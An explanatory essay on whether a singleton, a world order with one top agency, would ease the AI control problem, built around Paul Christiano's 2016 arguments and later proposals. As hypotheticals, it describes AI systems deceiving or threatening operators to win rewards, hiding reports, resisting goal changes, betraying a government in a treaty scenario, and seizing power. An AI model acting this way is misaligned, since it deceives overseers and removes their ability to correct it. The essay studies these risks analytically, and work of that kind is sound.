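# Would a Singleton Make the AI Control Problem Easier?

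## What a singleton is and what AI control means

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the early 2000s. The term has since become common in writing about advanced artificial intelligence, because an AI far more capable than anything else on Earth, or the people who command it, might be able to rule unopposed. AI control, as Bostrom and others used the phrase in the mid-2010s, is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. An operator is the person, company or state the AI works for.

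Some people expect AI control to be easier under a singleton than in a world of many competing powers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at Berkeley, replied in 2016 that a would-be singleton would also have to solve AI control. The dispute depends on two terms that are easy to misread. A singleton does not have to be a machine, or even a government, and "control" has gained another meaning since then.

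### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom borrowed the set-theory term for a set with exactly one member to describe a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

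The size of the domain a singleton must control depends on which other agents are close enough to affect it. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton vary widely. One is a democratic world republic, in which states would become something like provinces, and companies and households would live under laws passed by a world legislature. Another is a world dictatorship, which could have the same structure with one person at the top. A superintelligent machine would also qualify if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload", a human mind that has been copied into a computer and enhanced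 until it is superintelligent, once it had achieved world domination.

Two further examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures might come to hold the same basic values, and the "agency" would be those values together with everyone who holds them. In the second, a moral code that has followers treat one another better than outsiders might spread until everyone had adopted it. A company that follows the code would, for example, offer its best terms to suppliers who also follow it. Once enough firms, states and households have joined, and can check on one another and punish cheats, a company that holds out loses business, so it joins out of self-interest. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, which a code covering only table manners would not do.

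Bostrom deliberately uses the word "agency" broadly enough to include a code, which has no office or head of state. He regards world government in the ordinary sense as one of many types of singleton, and he warns against assuming that a singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity or micromanagement. It could contain a wide variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its aims. A machine singleton might only maintain a few background conditions, such as peace, and a household could live under it without noticing.

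On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. These arise when many parties would all do better if everyone kept to a common rule, yet each has reason to break it. An arms race is the standard example. Every state would be richer and safer if they all stopped, but none dares to stop alone. A body above the states could make them stop together, and so could a code that each state had adopted and could enforce on the others.

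Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes a singleton as a regime that has solved the major global problems of coordination and bargaining. Later debate often overlooks his point that a singleton is equally compatible with a future that many people shape together and with one that a narrow group has captured for itself. The term specifies how many agencies decide at the top, but not whose interests they serve, so someone could fear capture by a small group and still want a singleton. Bostrom listed advantages and disadvantages, and thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some sort.

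Much writing about AI uses the term more narrowly. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026), for instance, uses "the Singleton" for the one self-improving AI that overtakes its rivals and then destroys or cripples them. That AI also fits Bostrom's definition, but it is only one kind of singleton, and a claim about it may be false of other kinds. For example, a world republic that grew out of treaties over a century would not need a sudden technical breakthrough.

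The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Scholars of international relations reserve "multipolar" for worlds with more than two centres of power, but the word is also used for any world with more than one (EA Forum, 2021).

A decisive lead is an advantage large enough to let one actor overpower all the others, and it is one route from a multipolar world to a singleton. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the situation, since a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

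### AI control in the sense of 2016

Suppose the state has an AI watch the border, the company has one do its purchasing, and the household has one look after its savings. The state, the company and the household are the operators, and each wants its AI to do what the operator intends.

Christiano's blog essay *Scalable AI control* defines the control problem as how to make AI systems carry out people's wishes "to the best of their abilities". By this definition, a savings AI that did nothing would harm nobody, but the household using it would not have solved its control problem, because the AI could be doing a great deal more to help.

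Christiano then restates the aim as closing the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can serve other values. Suppose the best AI on the market is superb at maximizing an account balance. The household wants something harder to write down: security in old age, some money for the children, no lawsuits, and no dealings it would be ashamed of. If the AI performs much better for the crude goal than for the real one, there is a gap. Christiano expects one because AI methods may be especially good at objectives that come as a reward signal or a simple formula, and human wants may fit neither.

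Performance across such different goals seems hard to compare directly, so Christiano looks at the intermediate steps that nearly all goals share. Almost anyone with long-range plans can use money and safety. The household can therefore compare how good the AI is at earning money that the household will control with how good it would be at earning money for some other purpose.

One of his examples shows how control can work at first and then fail. Give the user a button that delivers a reward to the AI, and let the AI learn from those rewards, a method that researchers call reinforcement learning. The household presses the button whenever it likes the result. With a weak AI this is fine. When the AI becomes a better investor than anyone in the family, they can no longer tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, and the AI learns to produce plans that look good. There is a worse difficulty.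 The training has aimed the AI at the reward and not at the family's approval, so a capable enough AI may deceive or threaten the family to get the button pressed. (Christiano's own AI plans parties, which makes the threats a little funnier.)

Christiano calls a control technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems grow more capable. Neither the button nor imitation is scalable. An AI that learns to drive by copying a human driver will copy the human's delay before braking, and will never drive much better than the human, however good the learning method becomes. The operator ends up with an AI that lags behind what other methods could achieve. Christiano counts this as a shortcoming too, even though nobody is deceived or threatened.

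Christiano guessed in the same essay that doing nothing special would probably be enough, because people would learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI capable of much. He studied the bad cases as a hedge and to find research problems worth working on now.

Most researchers today call this problem alignment, and Christiano had switched to that word by 2018. Since about 2023, "AI control" has also meant safeguards against AI that may be misaligned. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses the term this way in its textbook. In his 2016 remarks about singletons, Christiano used it in the older sense.

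In either vocabulary, AI control means that the AI does what its operator wants, even if what the operator wants is bad. For example, if a cruel government's AI does exactly what the government wants, AI control has succeeded.

### Obedience, ownership and dealings between operators

People who argue about singletons and AI tend to conflate three questions: whether an AI does what its operator wants, who the operator is, and how operators deal with one another. States, companies and households face all three, and can handle one well and another badly.

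The state tells its AI to keep the border quiet, and the AI does so by deleting reports of incidents before ministers can read them. This is a failure of control in Christiano's sense, regardless of whether the ministers are good or bad people and whether the neighbouring states are friendly or hostile.

It can be hard to say who the operator is. The household probably rents its savings AI from a developer, and the developer may want customers to buy its own funds. An AI that steers the family towards those funds is doing what the developer wants. The glossary in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", but does not specify whose intentions count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk,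 Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that this party intends. It defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, as beginning when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. By that standard, the AI that steers the family towards its developer's funds is under control.

The state has a similar problem. Its border AI might answer to the cabinet, to parliament or to a general, and in a crisis, which one it obeys could decide who governs. On a world scale, this is the difference between a democratic republic and a dictatorship, both of which are singletons.

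Even if every AI obeyed and everyone agreed on whom it should obey, the state would still have rivals, the company competitors and the household neighbours. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's research, describes two countries racing to build AI as capable as people. Both know the dangers, but neither wants to limit its own AI. They build AIs that stay under their operators' control and help the two countries reach an agreement. Control gives each country a faithful and very able adviser, but it does not by itself remove the conflict between them.

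Bostrom usually divides the field in two. His 2017 paper distinguishes a control problem, how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from a political problem, how to get the people and institutions with such AI to use it for the common good. The slides of his talk that January, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, likewise list "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem" as separate tasks. That division is sound, but a discussion of singletons also has to separate two parts of the political problem, whether the world's powers have solved their major bargaining problems and whether those who hold power use AI for the common good. A singleton has by definition solved the first, whether it is governed by an elected assembly or a tyrant. If a tyrant had a perfectly obedient AI and no rivals, the remaining problem would be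 the tyrant's use of it. Decent governments could be at peace with one another and still be unable to rely on their AI.

Obedience and rivalry are separate questions, but they can affect each other. The most common link between them is the speed, money or capability an actor loses by using a controlled AI instead of an uncontrolled one. This loss is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes its two extremes. At zero, nobody has a reason to leave an AI unaligned, and at the maximum, aligning the AI destroys all of its usefulness.

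The company with the purchasing AI will fall somewhere in between. If its careful AI takes a day over a contract that a competitor's careless one closes in an hour, the company loses business, even if it sincerely wants an AI that does as it is told. Christiano (2017), in the slides for a talk also named *Scalable AI control*, therefore made efficiency part of the goal. An aligned AI should be nearly as efficient as the unaligned one it replaces, because otherwise there is an incentive to skimp on alignment.

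## Why a would-be singleton must still control its own AI

A singleton would still have to control its own AI, even though it would have no careless competitors to lose business to. Christiano addressed the idea that a singleton would largely solve the control problem in two comments on the forum LessWrong on 19 March 2016. They were part of a long discussion with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who followed his proposals closely and doubted many of them.

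In one comment, Christiano took no position on how much a singleton matters, and he allowed that even a good medium-term outcome might require very good coordination. But he wrote that a would-be singleton will also need to solve AI control, and that he was just as happy to help with its problem as with the one facing an economy of actors who each use their own AI. For his own work, he concluded only that he did not want to count on a singleton forming and solving the problem for him. He doubted that working on AI in a way that helps a singleton form would be useful, and he regarded it as a separate problem.

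Christiano goes further in the other comment, writing that as far as he could tell, "the character of the control problem is essentially the same" whether a singleton or many actors use his methods. He also thought a singleton was likely eventually, and that human observers would probably see one relatively soon after wages fall below what a person can live on, if they had not seen one already. He thought this mostly because he expected politics to speed up along with technology.

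Christiano expected a singleton to form eventually, but he did not want his research to depend on it. These positions are consistent, because a singleton may form too late. If companies deploy AI they cannot control and a singleton forms ten years later, it cannot help during those ten years.

### The argument in steps

Christiano wrote a few informal sentences, and his reasoning is easier to test in numbered steps:

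1. A would-be singleton will rely on powerful AI to gain its position, to keep it, or to govern.
2. An actor that relies on powerful AI gets what it wants only if the AI does what the actor intends.
3. Having no rivals does not make an AI do what its operator intends.
4. Therefore a would-be singleton has to solve AI control, and its supremacy will not solve the problem for it.

The easiest claim to defend is that a lack of rivals does not make an AI obedient. If a world government held the reward button instead of the household, plans that merely look good would fool its ministers as easily as they fooled the family. Competitors played no part in that failure, so removing them would not prevent it.

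An actor that relies on AI needs the AI to do what the actor intends, almost by definition. The argument is therefore most likely to be wrong in assuming that a would-be singleton will rely on powerful AI at all. Bostrom defined the singleton so broadly that this cannot be true of every kind. Christiano's practical advice not to count on a singleton also depends on nobody being sure that one will form before the AI that needs controlling arrives, a premise the four steps leave out.

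Singletons differ a good deal in how they would use AI, and the argument does better with some than with others.

### An AI that rules

A superintelligent machine with no person or government above it could become a singleton without anybody having solved AI control. If it overtook every rival and ignored its makers, it would meet Bostrom's definition just as well as an obedient machine would. A failure of control is therefore one way to get a singleton, so the "must" in Christiano's claim applies only if people want the machine to rule as they intend.

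The people who build the machine therefore need to have control of it before it takes power. Correcting it afterwards would be difficult, since a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, including an internal one. An engineer who tries to rewrite the machine's goals is such a threat if the machine is disposed to preserve them. The builders could design it to accept correction, but they would have to solve that part of the control problem in advance.

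A ruling machine might also have a control problem of its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) lists "robust delegation" as one such problem: an agent that hands work to another agent, such as an AI system or a successor, needs that agent to be well aligned. It also lists the danger that a single AI system may consist of many processes that pursue different goals. A machine that designs a more capable replacement for itself, or delegates administration to less capable systems, would face both problems. In this sense, Christiano's claim holds even for a machine that nobody controls.

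### An institution that rules through AI

The argument fits best where people rule and AI does the work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI (AI about as capable as people in all areas) becomes a de facto world government. This might happen without anyone planning it, if AI improves itself fast enough once the project succeeds. The project might belong to a company, a country or a coalition of countries.

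Suppose the leaders of a would-be singleton govern through an AI that drafts the laws, watches the borders and reports to them each morning. The leaders are the singleton if the AI does what they intend, but if it steers them with false reports, the AI is the singleton and they are among its subjects, whether or not they know it. They need to control the AI from when they first risk their position on it until they stop ruling through it, and every upgrade makes that control uncertain again.

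Even a project with a monopoly on AGI development in one country would need to control its own AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a case in which the US government has pulled AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It suggests that the Defense Production Act might make this possible, since the act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The government might in effect ban the largest training runs outside its own project. It would have no rival at home, but it would not be a singleton, because foreign powers would remain. The report is about the safety features the project would still need.

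Even if AI control succeeds, people may worry about using an AI that somebody else trained. The March exchange raised the concern that they might get uneven trades or lose their property outright, and so might prefer a less safe design that at least claimed to serve them directly. Christiano replied that most people already depend on things they cannot inspect or understand, such as the design of their car, the programs they run and the handling of their investments. A software company that stole its customers' wealth would face legal consequences, and he did not think AI would fundamentally change this if control were solved.

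That reply is fair for companies, but it is weaker when the AI's provider also runs the courts, as an institution ruling the world through AI might well do. Another commenter in the exchange touched on the same difficulty, finding a sudden takeoff, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful in a short time, scarier than a slow one, partly because it is more likely to produce a singleton and lock in bad values. Controlling the AI would not remove that risk, because the bad values may be the operator's.

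### An institution that forbids powerful AI

If the agency at the top stops everyone else from building powerful AI and builds none itself, it has no powerful AI to control, and the assumption that a would-be singleton relies on such AI is false. This is the hardest case for Christiano's argument, and he worked out an example of it himself around eight months after the March comments.

Christiano (2016) argued in *Handling destructive technology* that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination but seems well worth doing. A reader on LessWrong doubted that anyone could coordinate tightly enough without AI doing "incredibly intrusive work all over the place". Christiano thought it was easy to imagine coordination without such intrusive AI, and described what he called a singleton-lite.

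In a hypothetical world like ours, a single agency has exclusive access to post-1950 technology. Its monopoly is like a modern state's monopoly on violence, and it need not run everything else. Nobody outside the agency can run an AI, because the agency controls all the powerful computers. Outsiders can't build such computers or the factories to make their chips either, because the agency also controls all semiconductor manufacturing, advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis.

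The agency would mostly have to defend factories, chip plants and datacenters. It would also have to stop criminals from building their own industry, but Christiano did not think this clearly required especially invasive surveillance. A parallel chip industry takes many people, so the agency could watch only for groups of hundreds of criminals working together, which governments already do.

He compared this with a world in which everybody has powerful computers and close surveillance prevents their misuse. He thought cheap human-level AI would be enough to watch every living person, and that much dumber systems could probably do most of the watching. But he thought people would be much better off if nobody had powerful computers, an arrangement that does not depend critically on AI.

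One reader pointed out that controlling post-1950 technology would mean controlling the internet, modern transport, agricultural automation and nearly every medical technology, and compared the result to Maoist China. Christiano answered that the date was only an analogy. An agency formed in 1935 to control post-1950 technology stands for one that might form gradually in the future to control, say, post-2040 technology. He also protested that he had said people can imagine such an agency, not that they should create one.

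Some of the readers' other complaints still apply after the correction about dates. One reader said that not even the risk of extinction justifies denying people basic liberties, and would rather accept destruction by AI. Christiano asked how the singleton-lite differs from state control of nuclear weapons in its effect on liberty. Another reader extended the comparison to civilian power plants, arguing that regulated companies and laboratories could keep using powerful computers if they made it clear that they were not building AI. An unconvinced critic asked whether "any bomb" and "nuclear bombs" were also the same thing. Much depends on which computers the rule covers, since one limited to a few hundred datacenters is a much smaller imposition than one that covers every laptop.

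One reader asked how anyone would get rid of the agency. Voters can dismiss a government, but what could counterbalance a body with sole access to high technology? Christiano saw no reason for the agency to be any more of a dictatorship than other governments, since a democracy can also pass and enforce laws. But this doesn't explain what would happen if an elected assembly voted to dissolve the agency and the agency refused. Bostrom had observed that when a single state goes wrong, other states may overtake it, intervene in it or take in its emigrants, and that these remedies would not be available under a bad singleton.

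These are reasons not to want a singleton-lite. They do not show that it would have an AI to control, so they cannot be used to defend Christiano's March argument. The complaints about leaks, however, are relevant to that argument. Critics pointed out that North Korea obtained nuclear weapons despite everyone's efforts to stop it. Christiano conceded that states had prevented most actors, but not all, from developing them. Another reader doubted that powerful AI would need a mature industry. If anyone with an ordinary computer and programming tools could build it, guarding chip factories would achieve little, and the barrier would give hackers and rival agencies a strong incentive to get around it.

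One reader made the objection by analogy, writing that a household that keeps good order among people would not do so after Magneto, a comic-book villain who can bend metal at will, moved in. Similarly, institutions that restrain people may fail to restrain something superhuman. Christiano answered that in a world with its house fully in order, nobody would get as far as building the dangerous AI.

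That answer is sound, but it requires a nearly perfect ban. A nuclear regime that stops most states largely succeeds, because a country with a few bombs does not usually bring the whole system down, whereas a single escape by an AI that nobody can control might. A monopoly on chips can be nearly perfect only as long as powerful AI needs a great many chips.

A more recent proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tries to deal with this through a coalition that would locate and consolidate existing AI chips, track new ones, and check how their owners use them in monitored facilities. The coalition would prohibit new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and monitor those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would enforce these rules with export controls, sanctions and visa bans.

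The coalition would also restrict some research, including research into AI algorithms that would undermine the agreement. Otherwise, somebody could find a way to produce the same AI with a training run too small for the limits to cover. Christiano's hypothetical agency has an easier start because it takes charge before the technology exists, whereas the coalition must first find chips that other people already own. A coalition with states outside it would not be a full singleton, but it would still do the main job of a singleton-lite, at least for computing.

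Christiano thought it unclear whether people could even run a stable singleton-lite without significant progress on AI control. He did not explain this at length, but he did say that powerful AI would make the whole undertaking significantly easier. One reason to take his doubt seriously is that such an agency would still have access to AI, even if no one else did. It would own every large datacenter in the world, and it would have to catch smugglers and find secret chip plants, which AI would be good at. Once it used AI for this, it would be ruling through AI and would need to control it as much as any other institution that does so.

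A would-be singleton may also need to control its own AI before it can impose a ban. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a "pivotal act" before AGI that can rapidly improve itself spreads to others, even if the attempt is risky. A pivotal act is a step that decisively changes the odds of a good outcome, and a standard example is shutting down all rival AGI projects. A group that enforces a ban this way must already have solved much of the control problem, or it could not trust its AI to carry out the order.

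Many bans would also be temporary. Since 2023, MIRI has sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) says the halt would last until humanity knows more. Whoever builds the AI after such a halt would still have to control it, so the halt would postpone the problem and give people time to work on it.

Christiano's argument therefore applies to every singleton except one that would enforce its ban on AI without powerful AI, prevent every violation, and never lift the ban. Such a singleton is possible, but it would have to do much more than "a world government bans AI" first suggests.

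### A world of shared, enforced norms

Bostrom's definition of a singleton also includes a world in which everyone follows one moral code and enforces it on everyone else. Such a world has no central operator, so each person, company and state that uses powerful AI must control the AI it uses.

Suppose the code forbids raiding a neighbour's bank account. The household accepts the code, but its savings AI finds that raiding accounts is very profitable. The neighbours can fine the household or refuse to deal with it, but that doesn't make the AI obey. The household has an incentive to control its AI but may not know how, and it needs a method before the AI becomes capable enough to break the code without anyone noticing. The code could usefully require every member to use only AI that has passed agreed tests, but somebody would have to invent tests that work.

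The AIs might follow the code themselves. A weak AI that others could monitor and punish might join out of self-interest, much as a holdout company would, and keep to the rules without obeying any operator. An AI that could hide its actions or withstand the punishment would not have that reason to join, and it is the kind of AI people would most want the code to constrain.

Christiano's claim would have a real exception if all sufficiently advanced minds came to hold the same good values, because an advanced AI would then hold them too and nobody would have to control it. But Christiano and MIRI's researchers, who disagreed about much else, both thought it possible to build a highly intelligent agent with a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can. If they were right, people could not rely on convergence and would have to build AI that shares the common values, which is a control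 problem again. A code could also forbid powerful AI altogether, but it would then depend on its members to catch every leak, as the singleton-lite depends on its guards.

### Failing to solve control and failing to help with it

Christiano's argument shows that a singleton that relies on powerful AI does not solve the control problem just by being a singleton. The argument's four steps give no support to the stronger claim that being a singleton does not help with control.

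Suppose researchers find a method that makes an AI obey but also makes it ten times slower. The company with the purchasing AI would lose too much business if it adopted the method. A singleton could accept the delay, so it could use a solution that would otherwise go unused. But it would still need the method the researchers found, so being a singleton would not by itself solve the control problem.

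Christiano had conceded something similar in another exchange with Dai. Dai worried that careful people would need time to make each new AI capability safe, while people with shorter planning horizons, or with simpler goals to pass on, would deploy it at once. Dai suggested that only a singleton could prevent the careful from falling further behind each time. Christiano agreed that a singleton could help, as it can with any technological risk, by blocking adoption of the technology responsible. But he thought this was very far from showing that a singleton is necessary.

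Christiano's claim that the control problem has "essentially the same" character in both worlds therefore needs separate support. A singleton and a household may both have to solve control, but the problem may be harder for one than the other. The singleton may have decades to test its AI before relying on it, while the household has less time because it would fall behind once its neighbours bought a better one. Christiano could accept this and still be right that the core difficulty, getting a very capable system to do what someone intends, exists in both worlds.

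### Control methods that need a singleton

Christiano said in an aside that he did not think MIRI's research at the time was helping a singleton to form, but he described MIRI as open to solving AI control in a way that works only if there is a singleton. He gave no example of such a method, though MIRI's way of thinking suggests what one might be like.

*Minimality principle* describes a design in which an AI keeps dangerous activity to a minimum. One such activity is searching every possible domain for strategies to reach a goal, so most routine operations would search within a single domain. Wider searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to approve them and have operators validate the results.

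If such an AI were asked for a vaccine, it would search biology and make some progress, then need to combine biology with manufacturing and logistics. It would stop and ask its programmers for permission. They would study the request, allow it, and have someone check the resulting plan. Each round might take days. A rival developer whose AI searched everything at once would have its vaccine on the market long before, and would win the customers. Under a singleton there would be no rival developer. People would still wait longer for the vaccine, but a careless AI would not displace the careful one.

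Requiring developers to understand their systems could have the same effect. MIRI held in 2017 that developers must be able to say what problem each part of their system is working on and why the parts interact safely, and that they should make only changes that keep this possible. Developers who followed this rule would have to reject any improvement that nobody understood, however well it performed. MIRI also expected that most approaches to AGI would be impossible to align after the fact without delays of several years, and a developer whose rivals are six months behind cannot wait that long.

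Engineers might also show that a control method works as long as no other powerful AI is trying to deceive the controlled AI or its operators. This result would be very useful in a world with one powerful AI, but much less useful in a world with thousands.

Christiano was looking for methods that people could use with or without a singleton, so he wanted a controlled AI to be nearly as efficient as an uncontrolled one. A researcher who can assume a singleton has an easier target, but must then ask when the singleton arrives. An actor still trying to become one has rivals, who can take advantage of its delays as they could anyone else's. MIRI's 2017 plan accounted for this by calling for a project with a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety measures, which would give it some of a singleton's freedom from pressure before it became one. A project without that lead needs a control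 method that works while it still has rivals.

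## How much control it takes to create and hold a singleton

If creating a singleton depends on AI, the AI has to win a war, enforce a treaty or run most of an economy before the singleton exists, while there are still rivals. Its operators have to trust it with the means to do so. How good their control must be depends on the task and on what they give the AI to do it with.

### A project that pulls ahead

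Suppose a government project builds AI that improves much faster than anything its rivals have. The lead may never become decisive, since research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Even if it does become decisive, the project's leaders still have to turn it into power over other states. Forethought suggests, in a list it calls speculative, that superintelligence might let them automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force.

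These jobs require different amounts of trust in the AI. An AI that only designs weapons could in principle stay in a laboratory, where engineers test each design before anyone uses it. Disarming a nuclear power is much harder to supervise. The AI would have to find every missile and submarine and disable them at almost the same moment, because the enemy could launch any weapons that were left. The leaders could not rehearse this against the real enemy, and they might be no better at judging the AI's plan than the household was at judging its investments.

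Keeping the AI in a laboratory is also less of a safeguard than it sounds. An AI that can design weapons to defeat a great power will probably understand its own situation and be able to act independently. After the victory, its operators would want it to search every country for secret weapons and AI projects, which would require access to networks, sensors and armed force almost everywhere.

The unplanned world government that Forethought describes would start from a design choice. Any project that builds AGI must decide which written principles to align it to. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word wherever the principles are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the AI and the systems that the AI builds. If AI research by AI led quickly to superintelligence, the board would decide what happened to the world next, including whether to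 give power back to other governments.

The argument assumes that alignment is achievable. Without that assumption, the board's final authority would be only formal. Forethought's scenario therefore describes what might happen to a developer who has already solved control.

Governments could resist a project that tried to create a singleton. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to succeed, because its own government has much more hard power and can take the company over. If a government ran the project, foreign states could threaten war or withhold parts that chipmakers need until they received a copy of the AI. Frightened outsiders might also steal the AI, bomb the project, or take shortcuts on safety to catch up. Forethought therefore wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and believable promises about their sovereignty.

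It also suggests that the project's first constitution should expire after some years, as the founding agreement of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, so that the members can negotiate a better one. This is sensible, but it requires more of the AI, which would have to obey the first board faithfully and then the board that replaced it, even if the first board no longer wanted to leave.

### A treaty that AI enforces

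Rival powers might create a singleton by agreement. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AIs help arrange a treaty between their countries. The two sides design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it.

The treaty would be worth little without this provision, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have reason to disarm if the other could retrain Consensus-1 on its own. But the provision also removes the usual remedy for a badly built AI, which is to change it. Designers could soften this by letting the major powers change Consensus-1 only if they all agree. The powers could then correct any fault that all of them noticed and wanted to correct, but a fault that favoured one of them would probably remain.

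Each country also needs to control the AI that negotiates for it. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which the United States slows down to make its AI safer, the American AI is aligned and the Chinese one is not. The Chinese AI betrays its government, the treaty is a trick, and a bloodless coup later brings a pro-American government to power in China. In a variant called Rogue Replication, the two countries' AIs advise their governments to build Consensus-1 with both governments' aims in mind, and the world flourishes without coming under American control. An AI enforces a treaty in both versions, but the outcome for China depends on whom its AI was working for during the negotiations.

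The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan, unlike the earlier scenario, which was a forecast. In this "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In 2035 they reach AI that at least matches the best human experts at nearly all mental work, and they stop there for at least five years. During that time, researchers study these AIs exhaustively, set different AIs to look for signs of misalignment in one another, and automate a great deal of alignment research. The countries keep their armies for most of the story, and only near the end do they hand power to AIs they consider aligned.

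This order of events is much safer than asking an AI to enforce the peace on the first day, but it doesn't settle what happens to the weapons. Nine states have nuclear arms, and some of them may refuse to give them up. As science and industry advance, small states could also learn to make terrible weapons. A coalition could try to build perfect defences, but a defence against engineered diseases might mean living in bunkers or accepting tiny protective machines in everyone's blood, and voters may not want either. They might well prefer that the coalition stop hostile states from making the diseases. So a treaty among willing powers can end with AI disarming the unwilling ones, which takes much the same abilities as conquest.

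The enforcer also has to be stronger than any signatory that tries to leave. If a great power could switch off the surveillance on its own territory and defeat any force sent to restore it, the treaty would last only as long as that power wanted it to. The signatories would therefore have to give AI enough military force that human armies could not defeat it. They would need to be confident in the AI beforehand, because they could not take the force back.

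### AIs that merge

In 2019, Wei Dai described two ways AI might concentrate power without a war or a treaty between people. AI could make very large organisations efficient, and AIs could coordinate with one another easily, for example by merging.

A company with a million employees spends much of its effort on managers, contracts and audits, because the employees have aims of their own. A million copies of one AI that all wanted the same thing would need far less supervision. A company or state staffed by such copies could grow past the size at which human organisations become unwieldy, and might eventually absorb its rivals. But a fault in the AI could appear in every copy on the same day, which would be a much bigger problem for the organisation's leaders than one dishonest employee.

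A singleton could also form if the strongest AIs kept merging until one remained. If the AIs of two rival companies each expected to waste a fortune fighting the other, they could instead build a single successor and transfer everything they control to it. The successor would pursue both sets of aims, weighted perhaps 60 to 40 to reflect the two AIs' relative strength. Each AI would first have to check that the successor really had the agreed aims, which may be easier for AIs that can inspect a program than for diplomats who have to guess at each other's intentions.

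A singleton could form this way without any human control. To benefit from it, people would have to let their AIs give up independence, and the merger would preserve each operator's interests only as well as that operator's AI had represented them. If the AI managing a family's savings had learned to please the family instead of serving it, it would carry that fault into the merger, and the family would no longer have its own AI to correct.

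Merging may also suit disobedient AIs better than obedient ones. An AI that wants as much of something as possible can bargain over shares, but one that wants to do whatever its operator asks would have to account for orders the operator has not yet thought of. It is hard to say what a 60–40 mixture of two people's future orders would be.

### Control has to come first

On each of these routes, an AI gains great power before the singleton exists. The creators gain freedom from rivals and decades for testing only once the singleton is secure, which is too late to help them check the AI they need to secure it.

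A world republic formed through ordinary politics would avoid this circularity, but it would have to form before powerful AI is developed. That seems unlikely unless politics speeds up or AI development slows down.

Despite the circularity, a singleton could still help with later AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI which creates a singleton has an 80% chance of doing what its operators intend. Suppose also that building a much smarter successor has a 50% chance of going well if it is rushed and a 90% chance after a century of careful work. The chance that both steps go well is then 40% with the rushed successor and 72% with the careful one. The extra time improves only the second step, so it can't raise the total above 80%.

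The value of a singleton for control depends on how much less control over AI it takes to create one than its operators would eventually need. If creating a singleton already requires all the control they would ever need, the extra time it gives them is of little use. But if it requires much less, they could have a good point at which to pause and improve their control.

### Stopping once the singleton exists

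A 2026 proposal on LessWrong argues for stopping there. Its author would prefer countries to agree on a pause today, but wants a plan in case they don't. The author argues that once one country, coalition or AI gains lasting military supremacy over the world, the race is over and the winner has no good excuse for continuing towards superintelligence. This supremacy means a worldwide monopoly on force and a ban on more powerful AI. States would otherwise keep their sovereignty, so the arrangement is close to Christiano's singleton-lite.

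The author thinks such supremacy is likely to come within a lifetime, because otherwise hostile powers would point weapons at each other forever, with better and better AI, and none would ever gain or use a decisive lead. One commenter objected that a single power may seem natural only because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Around 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the world would probably see a world government, a catastrophic war or a population collapse by the end of the century, but none of these happened. The author answered that weapons had changed less after the hydrogen bomb than Russell expected, and that AI would bring back rapid change. The commenter was not satisfied, because Russell had thought the standoff was unstable even without new weapons. Historical examples support both sides. The roughly 300 states of the Holy Roman Empire have become about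 seven, but the wider system of independent states has lasted for centuries.

The proposal's central claim is that a large number of AIs, each about as clever and well-meaning as an ordinary AI researcher, might manage to keep the peace and block rival AI if they checked one another and stayed loyal to human institutions. This task is narrow and involves few deep questions of value. The proposal compares the AIs to uploaded human minds. One could trust some people, in a billion copies, to enforce a few basic rules and otherwise leave everyone alone. A few years of experiments might be enough to make AI similarly trustworthy, without a fundamental breakthrough.

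Scaling up to the limits of intelligence takes longer than securing the peace, and it raises problems that an AI securing the peace does not have to solve. Each generation of AI must be good and wise enough to build a successor that is also good and wise enough to build the next. The AIs may come to think in concepts that people cannot follow, and they may model human minds so well that nobody can tell their advice from manipulation. It would then be unclear what following a person's instructions even means, since the AI could so easily control what the person asked for.

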